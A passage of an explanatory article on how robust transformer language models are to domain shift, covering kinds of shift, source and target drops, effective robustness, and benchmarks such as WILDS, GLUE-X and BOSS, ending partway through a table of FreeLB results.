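# Robustness of transformer language models to domain shift: evidence, evaluation and research directions

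## What does it mean for a language model to be robust to domain shift?

A language model is a neural network that estimates which words are likely to follow a piece of text or fill a gap in it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that computes how each word of the input relates to the others. People train these models on text from some sources and use them on text from others. For example, a classifier trained on product reviews may be used to sort tweets, and a translation system trained on newspapers may be used to translate forum comments. Domain shift is the difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it is used on. It often reduces accuracy, and a model is robust to the extent that its accuracy does not fall.

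For a long time, the standard way of testing models did not measure robustness to domain shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) would randomly split one dataset into training and test sets, so that both came from the same source. By that measure, progress was fast. On GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. Over the same years, other studies found that models with excellent scores on random splits did much worse when the genre, the topic or the group of people writing changed.

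### From raw text to a task

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict withheld words, usually the next word, in a very large body of text, which requires no human labels. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as reviews labelled with the correct verdict. This changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output).

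A user can also skip fine-tuning and leave the model's weights unchanged. In zero-shot use, the prompt describes the task and the model answers directly. In-context learning, also called few-shot prompting, adds a few worked examples to the prompt before the real question.

Because each stage uses its own text, the terms "in-distribution" (ID, from the same source as the training data) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD, from a different source) mean little unless the training data is specified. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish between the distributions of the pretraining, fine-tuning and test text. A tweet can be OOD relative to product reviews used for fine-tuning but ID relative to web text used for pretraining. In-context learning has no fine-tuning set. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) treat the shift in this case as the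 difference between the worked examples in the prompt and the text that the model has to handle.

### Domains, and how they can differ

Informally, a "domain" is any body of text with a common topic, style, source or medium, and no precise rule separates one domain from another. Calderon and colleagues formally define a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X,Y), where X is the input and Y the correct output. Domain shift means that the source domain S, where the training data came from, and the target domain T, where the model is used, have different distributions: P_S(X,Y) ≠ P_T(X,Y).

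The Y in this definition matters. Two domains can contain much the same sentences and still differ, because the right answers differ. Since P(X,Y) equals both P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y), one can ask which factor has changed, and Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sets out the standard cases:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. A translation system trained on news articles receives social media comments full of slang and typos, but the right translation of any given sentence is what it always was.
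- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. A third of the training reviews were neutral, and half of the incoming texts are.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. A comment containing a reclaimed slur is an insult from an outsider and friendly banter within the community.

Michel adds sub-population shift, where the training data already mixes domains, such as American and British English, and only their proportions change.

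These are idealisations, and a real move from one kind of text to another usually involves several of them at once. Michel also points out that the bare definition is too broad to be useful. If the target domain reversed every label, the distribution would have shifted, but no amount of robustness would help because the two tasks would contradict each other. Robustness therefore only makes sense if the task stays roughly the same. It is often unclear how much the task can change, as in the Amazon example below.

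### Natural shifts, edited examples and attacks

In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues sort the different ways researchers obtain OOD test data into separate lines of work.

A natural shift is a difference between sets of texts that people produced for their own purposes. The texts may differ in genre (fiction and Wikipedia, or a professional critic's verdict and a long amateur review) or come from different sub-populations, such as reviews of restaurants and of films, or comments by different demographic groups. The researcher uses existing texts as test data and scores the model with the same measure as on the source domain.

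Researchers build other test sets to expose a suspected shortcut. In natural language inference, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the crowdworkers who wrote contradictory sentences often just added a negation, so words like "no" and "never" predicted the label "contradiction" in the training data. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data but not in general. Another is heavy word overlap between the two sentences, which predicts that one follows from the other. To catch models that rely on overlap, McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate pairs that share most of their words although one does not follow from the other. A challenge set is a test set whose examples someone chose or wrote because models fail on them.

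In an adversarial attack, the attacker targets a particular trained model and makes small changes to an input, such as turning "place" into "plcae" or swapping in a synonym, until the model's answer changes even though a human reader would give the same answer as before. Researchers usually measure the share of attacks that succeed and the number of queries they take, so the result depends on the attacker as well as the model.

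Predicting how a model will do on next year's news or another department's documents requires evidence about natural shifts. Challenge sets are good diagnostic tools, but their examples are picked for difficulty, so we can't infer from a low score how often such examples occur. Calderon and colleagues tested more than 14,000 domain shifts in naturally occurring text, across 21 models and seven tasks. They concluded that challenge sets tend to overstate the problem, although they found difficult shifts in every task. Attacks need their own remedies. Michel distinguishes "local" shifts, which come from transforming individual inputs, from other shifts, and argues that researchers should address local shifts specifically.

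The boundary between natural and adversarial shifts is blurry in practice. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the sentiment test set DynaSent among benchmarks for natural shifts while describing its construction as adversarial.

### Two meanings of "distributional robustness"

The phrase "distributional robustness" has two uses that are easily confused. The one relevant to domain shift describes a model whose accuracy stays consistent across domains. That accuracy also needs to be high, both in the source domain and elsewhere. A classifier that answers "neutral" to every input scores a consistent 33% on every three-class test set with equally sized classes, but it is useless.

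The other use refers to a training method, distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the model's average loss (a measure of error) over the training set. The robust variant, as Michel describes it, minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a family that the developer specifies beforehand. Whether the resulting model is robust in the descriptive sense has to be tested, and depends partly on whether the family includes a distribution similar to the domain where the model is later used.

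The meaning of "robustness" on its own also varies. Hupkes and colleagues use the word only for a model's ability to avoid spurious correlations, and treat generalisation across domains as a separate type.

### An example: from Amazon reviews to tweets

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained transformer from Google, to classify Amazon product reviews as positive, neutral or negative. They labelled one-star reviews negative, three-star reviews neutral and five-star reviews positive, and dropped reviews with two or four stars. They trained the model on 10,000 reviews per class and then, while choosing datasets for their benchmark BOSS, tested it on six other sentiment datasets.

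| Test set | Text | Classes | Average length (words) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (source) | product reviews | 3 | 55 | 90.94 |
| DSC | Amazon product reviews | 2 | 130 | 95.63 |
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 229 | 92.69 |
| Yelp | customer reviews | 3 | 132 | 89.25 |
| SST | sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 75.16 |
| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 20 | 49.90 |
| DynaSent | sentences selected or written to be hard | 3 | 14 | 47.38 |

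The model appears to transfer fully to film reviews, where it performs slightly better than in its source domain, and to transfer very poorly to tweets. Both conclusions need some care.

IMDb has no neutral class. It labels reviews with one to four stars out of ten as negative and those with seven to ten as positive, and leaves out everything in between. Sentiment classifiers struggle with neutral reviews. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) reports F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) for a different model on Amazon reviews of 89.4 for positive reviews, 86.6 for negative ones and only 53.7 for neutral ones. Leaving out the neutral class makes a test set easier, and the only other two-class set in the table, DSC, also has a score above the source. DSC also consists of Amazon reviews, so it is probably a fairer baseline for IMDb than the source is. Moving to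 film reviews lowers the score by about 3 points relative to DSC, rather than raising it by 2 relative to the source.

For the tweets, consider first what a score of 49.90% amounts to. In the official test set, which Nakov, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2016 Task 4*, describe, 10,342 of the 20,632 tweets are neutral. That is 50.1%, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have done as well as T5-large. (It does not follow that T5-large did answer "neutral" every time.)

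All three kinds of change occur here. The inputs are short and informal. The class proportions changed from equal thirds in training to half neutral, a third positive and a sixth negative. The meaning of "neutral" also changed, because Nakov and colleagues included objective statements in that class, whereas a three-star review normally contains opinions, though not decisive ones.

The tweets are also hard to label. Five people rated each one on a five-point scale, and for 7,928 tweets (38%) no rating had a majority, so the organisers averaged the ratings. Some of those disagreements will have been between "positive" and "highly positive", which the three-class version merges, but some of the difficulty probably carries over to that version.

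DynaSent is a more extreme case. Potts and colleagues built most of it from real sentences in Yelp reviews. For the test set, they picked 3,600 sentences on which an existing classifier, trained mostly on Amazon reviews, scored exactly at chance. They added 720 sentences that crowdworkers had produced by editing real ones to try to fool a second classifier. Many such attempts failed, but Potts and colleagues chose the 720 so that this classifier also scored exactly at chance. A model tuned on Amazon reviews was bound to do badly on such a set. The table shows 89.25% on whole Yelp reviews and 47.38% on DynaSent, and the website can hardly be the reason for the gap, since the DynaSent test set consists largely of single sentences from Yelp.

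Bad labels don't explain the low score either, since at least four of five annotators agreed on every test sentence, and Potts and colleagues estimated human F1 at 88 to 90. The definition of "neutral" may partly explain it. DynaSent uses the word for sentences that convey no sentiment, and leaves out sentences with mixed sentiment. When Potts and colleagues had part of SST relabelled by this standard, only 44 of about 230 "neutral" sentences kept that label. A model that learned "neutral" from three-star reviews learned a somewhat different concept.

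A model's drop in score on a new dataset reflects both domain shift and the difficulty of that dataset. For a rough sense of how much each contributes, compare T5-large, which was tuned on Amazon reviews, with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that Yuan and colleagues ran zero-shot on the same data. Without that tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85.63% on Amazon, 77.04% on SST, 74.46% on DynaSent and 68.33% on the tweets. Its score was 17 points lower on the tweets than on Amazon, while T5-large's was 41 points lower. This suggests that difficulty accounts for a good part of the drop on tweets and less of the drop on DynaSent, but the evidence is weak. The two models differ in much besides their tuning, and Yuan and colleagues warn that large models' pretraining data may have included these public datasets.

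The table omits the most helpful comparison, which is the score of the same T5-large after fine-tuning on tweets. If that score were 55%, training on Amazon reviews instead of tweets would account for only about 5 points of the classifier's 41-point fall, and the remaining 36 would reflect a harder test. If it were 80%, most of the fall would be a failure to transfer. Calderon and colleagues use "source drop" for the fall from the source score and "target drop" for the shortfall against a model trained on the target domain.

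## How is robustness to a single shift measured?

The two drops need three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, ST is the same model's score on the target domain, and TT is the score on the target domain of a model trained there. The source drop is SD = SS − ST and the target drop is TD = TT − ST, from which it follows that

SD = TD + (SS − TT).

The term in brackets is the difference between two in-domain scores. It doesn't depend on how well a model transfers, and a positive value suggests that the target domain is harder than the source.

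### Four kinds of shift

Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary domains, A, B and C. A model trained and tested in the same domain scores 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C. Each of the two drops can be positive or negative, which gives four scenarios.

| Shift | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
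| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| C to A | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 | No Challenge |

A developer who knows only the source drop can't tell the first two rows apart. In the move from A to B, training data from B would add 5 points, but in the move from A to C, training data from C would make the model worse, so the 15-point fall is no reason to collect any. In the move from C to A, the score rises by 15 points, so nobody notices a problem, even though a model trained on A would do better still.

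A model trained on another domain can outperform one trained on the target domain. Noise can produce this result when the shift has little effect. Calderon and colleagues also suggest a less trivial cause, which they illustrate with mathematics problems. A model trained on graduate problems may solve elementary ones better than a model trained only on elementary ones. Conversely, a model trained on elementary problems may solve the warm-up questions in a graduate set, while a model trained on the graduate set may fail to learn even the basics because the material is too hard.

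### What Calderon and colleagues found

Measuring both drops requires training data in every domain, because each domain must serve as both source and target. Many earlier benchmarks had only test data for their target domains. Calderon and colleagues assembled seven tasks with five or six domains each, and gave all domains of a task the same amount of training data. They also kept class proportions equal across domains, so the shifts are mostly in topic. Sentiment analysis, for example, covers reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines.

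They fine-tuned 12 of the 21 models they tested. Those 12 have between 60 and 737 million parameters (weights). They gave the other nine, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prompts containing worked examples from the source domain. All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier. The table gives results for two of the larger fine-tuned models, RoBERTa-large on the first four tasks and T5-large on the three that require writing text.

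| Task | Average in-domain score | Average cross-domain score | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Natural language inference | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.3 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Question generation | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
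| Summarisation | 62.4 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Title generation | 66.5 | 65.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

(The scores are F1 for the first four tasks and, for the others, BERTScore, which estimates how close the output is in meaning to a reference text.)

The table has only one column for the average drop because the average source drop and the average target drop are equal. Each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so differences in difficulty cancel out in the average. They do not cancel in a single shift or in a study that covers only hard targets.

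In six of the seven tasks, the average drop is 3 points or less. The exception is aspect-based sentiment, where the model identifies the opinion about each feature of a product, such as a laptop's battery. The vocabulary of features changes completely between laptops and restaurants. Even in sentiment analysis, where the average drop is 3 points, a model trained on the target domain would have scored almost 20 points higher for one pair of domains.

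Larger fine-tuned models scored higher both in-domain and across domains, and their scores dropped less from one to the other, especially in classification. More tuning data also raised both scores. In classification, it reduced the worst drops but barely changed the average drop. In summarisation and title generation, the drops grew with more data, plausibly because a model tuned on more source-domain text also learns more that is specific to that domain.

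Calderon and colleagues tested the prompted models on three domains per task, mostly with four worked examples. The domain of the examples mattered, but less than the domain of a fine-tuning set. More examples usually raised both scores and sometimes slightly widened the gap. For GPT-3.5, a single example was often worse than none, perhaps because the model copied the example's label. The effect of model size was less clear than for fine-tuned models, since the largest Llama 2 model did unexpectedly badly on two tasks.

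On the same three domains, the best fine-tuned model for sentiment scored 95.5 in-domain and 91.7 across domains, while GPT-4 scored 95.2 and 94.7. Across domains, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat the best fine-tuned model in sentiment analysis, aspect-based sentiment and summarisation, and both scored below it in the other four tasks. A model with a small drop can still score well below another model. In question answering, GPT-4 had essentially no average drop but scored 71 points, well short of the fine-tuned model's 83.5.

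#### How often does a large source drop just mean a harder target?

The most extreme case is GPT-3.5 on aspect-based sentiment, where the worst source drop was 37.0 points and the worst target drop was 2.4. The shift with the 37.0-point source drop had a target drop of at most 2.4 points, so the difference in difficulty between the domains accounts for at least 34.6 points of the source drop.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that harder targets "often" explain large source drops, based on a correlation, not a count of cases. For each task, they calculated R², the share of the variation in source drops that SS − TT accounts for. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 for prompted models. For fine-tuned models, it was at least 0.75 in five tasks, but only 0.34 in sentiment analysis and 0.27 in aspect-based sentiment.

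SS − TT is part of the source drop by definition, so R² is bound to be high wherever the target drop varies little. Calderon and colleagues point out that a high R² doesn't show that the target drop is zero. The two tasks with low R² are also the ones where fine-tuned models had the largest average drops. A harder target domain therefore explains the source drop best where domain shift did little damage.

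The scenario counts support the same conclusion. If the shift had no effect, the order of SS, TT and ST would be random, and the Classic scenario would occur a third of the time. For fine-tuned models, it occurred in more than half of the shifts in most tasks. For prompted models, all four scenarios were common.

In every task, ST also correlated more strongly with TT than with SS. (This is mathematically linked to source drops varying more than target drops, since Var(SD) − Var(TD) = 2[Cov(ST,TT) − Cov(ST,SS)] when every domain plays both roles.) A model's score in its source domain is therefore a weak predictor of which new domains will be difficult, and even a small labelled sample from the target domain is worth having.

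Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled target data to train a second model, and someone with that much data would normally just use the second model. The target drop is therefore mostly a research tool, and practitioners see only the source drop in deployed systems.

The benchmark also omits many problems that occur in practice. When Calderon and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable questions across question-answering domains from 5% to 40%, RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5, but its worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6.

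### Effective robustness

Suppose a new training method produces a model that scores higher than the old one on both the source and target domains. The higher target score doesn't by itself show that the method improved robustness, because better models tend to do better on every domain.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to separate the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They studied classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the idea also applies to text. In their example, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but one would expect a higher score from a classifier that reaches 90% on the ordinary test.

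To say how much more, they looked at what ordinary models do. They plotted the ID and OOD accuracy of 78 models trained without any special attention to robustness, and fitted a trend β that gives the typical OOD accuracy for each level of ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the trend:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

The trend is a straight line only after rescaling both axes. Accuracy can't go above 100%, and moving from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while moving from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%. The logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), therefore stretches the ends of the range. Some researchers instead use the probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has a similar shape.

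Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose that ordinary models follow the line

logit(OOD) = 0.8 × logit(ID) − 0.6.

Model A has an ID accuracy of 90% and an OOD accuracy of 80%. The logit of 0.90 is 2.197, so the line gives 0.8 × 2.197 − 0.6 = 1.158, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 76.1%. Model A's effective robustness is therefore +3.9 points. Model B has an ID accuracy of 94% and an OOD accuracy of 82%. The line predicts 83.2% for Model B, so its effective robustness is −1.2 points, even though its OOD accuracy is higher than Model A's.

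The example also shows a problem with using the source drop to compare models. An ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy would lose 13.9 points under this shift, and one with 94% would lose 10.8. The drop shrinks as models improve along the line, even if nothing was done to make them more robust.

#### Which model should a user prefer?

Model B is the better choice for a user who needs correct answers on the target domain, because it is more accurate in both domains. The accuracy predicted by the trend doesn't matter to that user.

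Effective robustness helps researchers decide which method deserves further work. If the method behind Model A kept its 3.9-point gain when applied to a model with 94% ID accuracy, that model would score about 87% on the target domain, well above Model B's score. Researchers have to test case by case whether such gains persist as models improve.

Even for that purpose, effective robustness is not enough by itself, because a method can move a model above the line by making it worse. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of the model with the method minus that of the same model without it. If the developers of Model A had started from an ordinary model with 94% ID accuracy and 83.2% accuracy on the target domain, their method would have lowered target-domain accuracy by 3.2 points. In practice, on one test of consistency between neighbouring video frames,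 classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for one common architecture was −8.5 points. Taori and colleagues say a useful method should score positively on both measures.

Detecting small differences also requires a large test set. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so Model B's shortfall could easily be due to chance.

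### How good is the evidence for a trend?

Effective robustness only makes sense if ordinary models follow a trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Older theory does not predict such a trend. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, which allows a wide range of OOD accuracies for any given ID accuracy.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their accuracy on pairs of ID and OOD test sets. On many pairs, the models lay almost perfectly on a line when both accuracies were plotted on the probit scale. R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, paired with a later test set that imitates it. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy in the worst region. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other old methods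 fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data from the same source only moved models along the line.

They also offer a simple model of why this might happen. Let each input be a vector of d numbers. The two classes have means μ and −μ, with normally distributed noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a probit-scaled accuracy of θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply μ by a, push it a distance s in a random direction Δ, and multiply the noise by c. The new accuracy is

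probit(OOD) = (a/c) × probit(ID) + (s/cσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second differs between classifiers, but it is only of the order of 1/√d, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given θ. Language and photographs don't fit this setup, but the derivation shows that the line depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the models under test and on the noise keeping its shape.

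#### Where the trend fails

Both conditions can fail. Miller and colleagues checked the second by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, but only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, which changes that pattern.

Pretraining can break the first condition, since the extra data may contain information about the shift. Fine-tuned versions of pretrained models fell on the ordinary line for some datasets but not for others. The theory also doesn't obviously explain some failures. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

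Test sets built around a model's failures are another exception. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 were close to chance on it, while for better models each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They note that something similar happened in language. When the filtered commonsense test SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT scored 86%, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have been a mistake.

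For text the picture is more mixed than for images. (Awadalla and colleagues have since applied effective robustness to 350 question-answering models.) Using their benchmark BOSS, Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the model, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of weights they tuned, and found three patterns:

- OOD scores rise in a straight line with ID scores, but more slowly. This was the most common pattern and held for sentiment analysis, for finding names in text, and for most of the toxicity datasets.
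- OOD scores rise slowly at first and then steeply. This happened in question answering, for example from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions written to fool a model.
- OOD scores fall at first and then recover, in a V shape. This happened mainly in natural language inference.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn spurious correlations first and the actual task later. In question answering, this early learning does not transfer. In natural language inference, they think models first get better at spotting word overlap and similar cues, which lowers their performance on new data until they learn enough of the actual task.

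Part of this bend may come from the scale of the plots. Yuan and colleagues plotted raw scores, and a line that is straight on logit scales can look bent on raw ones. For example, the line logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 2.5 gives OOD scores of about 2, 8, 25 and 42 at ID scores of 20, 50, 80 and 90, so the OOD score rises slowly at first and then steeply. Replotting the question-answering results on logit scales would show whether any bend remains.

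Rescaling can't remove the V because it never changes the order of two scores. However, in the example shown, accuracy on the target dataset stays between roughly 28% and 38%. Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so the V is a movement around chance level. The dataset consists of examples written to fool models.

In one other case, OOD accuracy fell steadily as ID accuracy rose. The source was Civil Comments, a set of public comments labelled as toxic or not, and the target was AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by running automated attacks on such comments. They suspect that models that rely more on spurious correlations score better on the original comments but lose more accuracy when an attack removes those correlations.

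The negative trend in their results may have another cause. T0-3B, which they did not tune on this task, scored 10.60% on Civil Comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 89.70% and 20.17%. The two models' scores add up to about 100% on each dataset, as if T0-3B had called almost every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B almost none. If so, about a tenth of the Civil Comments test set is toxic and about four fifths of AdvCivil. Anything that made a model label fewer comments toxic would then raise its score on Civil Comments and lower its score on AdvCivil. The negative trend would be at least partly an effect of label shift, and would be little evidence of what the models had learned.

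So it is unsafe to assume a trend for a new pair of text domains. Before reporting effective robustness, a researcher should plot many ordinary models and check that they lie on a line.

### Models with different training data

A trend can also mislead when it fits well. Everything above assumes that the ID test set is in-distribution for all the models on the plot. That was reasonable when all the models were trained on ImageNet, but not once researchers began to compare them with CLIP and similar models, which learn from captioned images on the web and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. These models had remarkably high effective robustness on the usual plots.

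Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that much of this depends on the choice of ID test set. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used a newer version of the ImageNet test set as the OOD set. The YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models, and so looked more robust, when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the order reversed when it showed accuracy on a YFCC test set.

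A model does relatively badly on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data. The trend then predicts a low OOD accuracy for it, so an unremarkable OOD accuracy looks like a gain.

Their correction uses one ID test set for each training distribution and predicts OOD accuracy from all of them together. With two test sets, on which a model's accuracies are x and y, the prediction is

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b.

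The fit is a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is the distance above the plane. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets in various proportions.

The apparent advantage mostly vanished when both ID test sets were used. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness with ImageNet as the only ID test set and 0.00 with both. The average for YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also predicted accuracy much better, with R² in the LAION comparison rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

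These models had been used to fit the plane, so they would be expected to lie close to it. Shi and colleagues ran a stricter test on publicly available CLIP models that they had left out of the fit. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, but 7.49 points remained on the renditions.

A value near zero means that the models' accuracy on the two ID test sets already predicts their OOD accuracy. That OOD accuracy may still be high, so a value near zero doesn't mean that training on captioned web images was useless.

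This problem is worse for language models. T5-large, tuned on Amazon reviews, beat the untuned gpt-3.5-turbo on Amazon but scored 18 points lower on tweets. If T5-large lay on a rising trend, that trend would predict an even lower tweet score for gpt-3.5-turbo, because its Amazon score is lower. The effective robustness of gpt-3.5-turbo would then be more than 18 points, but some of that would arise only because T5-large was tuned on Amazon reviews and gpt-3.5-turbo was not.

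The correction is hard to apply to language models. Shi and colleagues tested it only on images, with two training sets at a time, and they assume that the ID test sets resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD set. The main obstacle is that the correction requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it can't be used directly on models with private training data. For those models, comparing accuracy on the target domain is easier to defend than reporting any figure for effective robustness, as long as the test examples were not in the training data.

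## How can a robustness gain be judged across many datasets?

A method that improves accuracy on one target domain may not help on another, so testing on a single dataset can mislead. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues compared three training methods designed for robustness with ordinary training on ten datasets: two of text, one of Python code and seven of images or molecules. On the text dataset of online comments, all three methods raised accuracy for the worst-scoring group of comments from 56.0% to between 65.6% and 70.0%. On the other text dataset, of product reviews, and on the code, all three scored slightly below ordinary training.

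Researchers therefore test methods on collections of datasets. The results depend a good deal on how the compilers chose those datasets.

### How four benchmarks choose their shifts

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to find shifts that deployed systems face. In CivilComments, a classifier flags toxic comments that mention one or more of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Its score is its lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is the toxic or the non-toxic comments about one identity. In Amazon, a model trained on reviews by about 5,000 users predicts the star ratings of other users' reviews, and in Py150 a model completes code from unfamiliar repositories. Koh and colleagues also required each shift to cause a large drop in performance, and the training data to come from several labelled domains so that a method could learn robustness from them.

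*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a question answering competition that used 18 datasets, with sources ranging from quiz shows to biology textbooks. The organizers chose datasets that they could convert to a single format, in which the answer appears word for word in a given passage. Ten teams trained systems on six of the datasets and could check their progress on six others, but they did not know which datasets made up the last six. The final score was the average F1 over the 12 datasets outside the training set, weighted equally.

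*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data of eight GLUE tasks and adds 15 test datasets. These are popular datasets from other domains with matching labels, chosen regardless of how hard models found them. The best of 19 fine-tuned models, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on the original tests and 74.6 on the new ones. Human annotators, who saw instructions and a few source examples, scored 87.1 and 80.1, so part of the models' drop in score probably reflects harder test data.

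Yuan and colleagues criticise GLUE-X for choosing datasets by popularity. Their own benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one source dataset and three targets, and follows three rules:

- The source dataset must be large and varied enough to teach the task.
- The datasets for a task must come from clearly different distributions. To check this, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that converts texts into vectors that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings.
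- The shift must be challenging, so a model tuned on the source dataset should do much worse on the targets.

The sentiment datasets SST and IMDb both consist of film reviews and have a similarity of 84.62 out of 100, so a benchmark with both would largely count one shift twice. BOSS includes SST but not IMDb, the easier of the two for T5-large. A 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, presents BOSS as a notable benchmark.

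#### The cost of choosing hard datasets

The third rule is useful because a dataset can't show much about methods for improving robustness if ordinary training already does as well on the target as on the source. But a benchmark built this way overstates how much accuracy models typically lose. T5-large has an average source drop of 33.5 points on the three sentiment targets in BOSS, compared with 15.9 points across all six candidates.

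GLUE-X reports much higher scores than BOSS on the same task. T5-large, fine-tuned on the two-class version of SST, averaged 93.8% on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. On the BOSS targets, T5-large averaged 57.5%. GLUE-X has no neutral class, which accounts for some of the difference, but the choice of datasets clearly matters too.

WILDS has the same bias, although Koh and colleagues document it unusually well. An appendix describes shifts they left out because performance did not drop. For text, these include shifts across product categories and years in Amazon reviews, and across users and years in Yelp reviews. Anyone estimating how often domain shift lowers performance needs these negative results as much as the benchmark itself.

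### Five methods against ordinary fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to compare five methods with ordinary fine-tuning. The counts and averages below are calculated from their published scores on the target datasets.

| Method | What it changes | Higher score than ordinary training | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | trains on slightly perturbed inputs | 9 of 15 | +0.92 |
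| Label smoothing | trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the given label | 7 of 15 | −0.24 |
| Focal loss | gives more weight to examples the model finds hard | 8 of 15 | −0.44 |
| EDA | adds training texts with words replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted | 2 of 6 | −1.94 |
| Ensemble | pairs the model with one that relies on known shortcuts, so that it learns something else | 1 of 9 | −10.53 |

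(EDA and the ensemble don't apply to every task, and the EDA row leaves out toxicity for a reason given below. The ensemble has exactly the same score, 17.79, on two inference datasets, which may be an error. Without those two, its average change is still −4.3.)

Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline. When source datasets are counted too, only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets. They also note that different methods tend to help, or fail to help, on the same datasets. For example, every method except the ensemble beat ordinary fine-tuning on SST. This may be a property of SST, but a baseline score that was low by chance would produce the same pattern, because every method is compared with that score.

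#### Is FreeLB better than ordinary training?

FreeLB, as *Virtual Data Augmentation* (2021) describes it, uses gradients to perturb the vectors that represent the input words. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the model's loss fastest, so the model trains on slightly harder versions of each text. On the 15 targets, FreeLB's gains over ordinary training are as follows.

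| Task | Gain on each target dataset (points) | Task average |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | DynaSent +0.56, SemEval −2.02, SST +1.50 | +0.01 |
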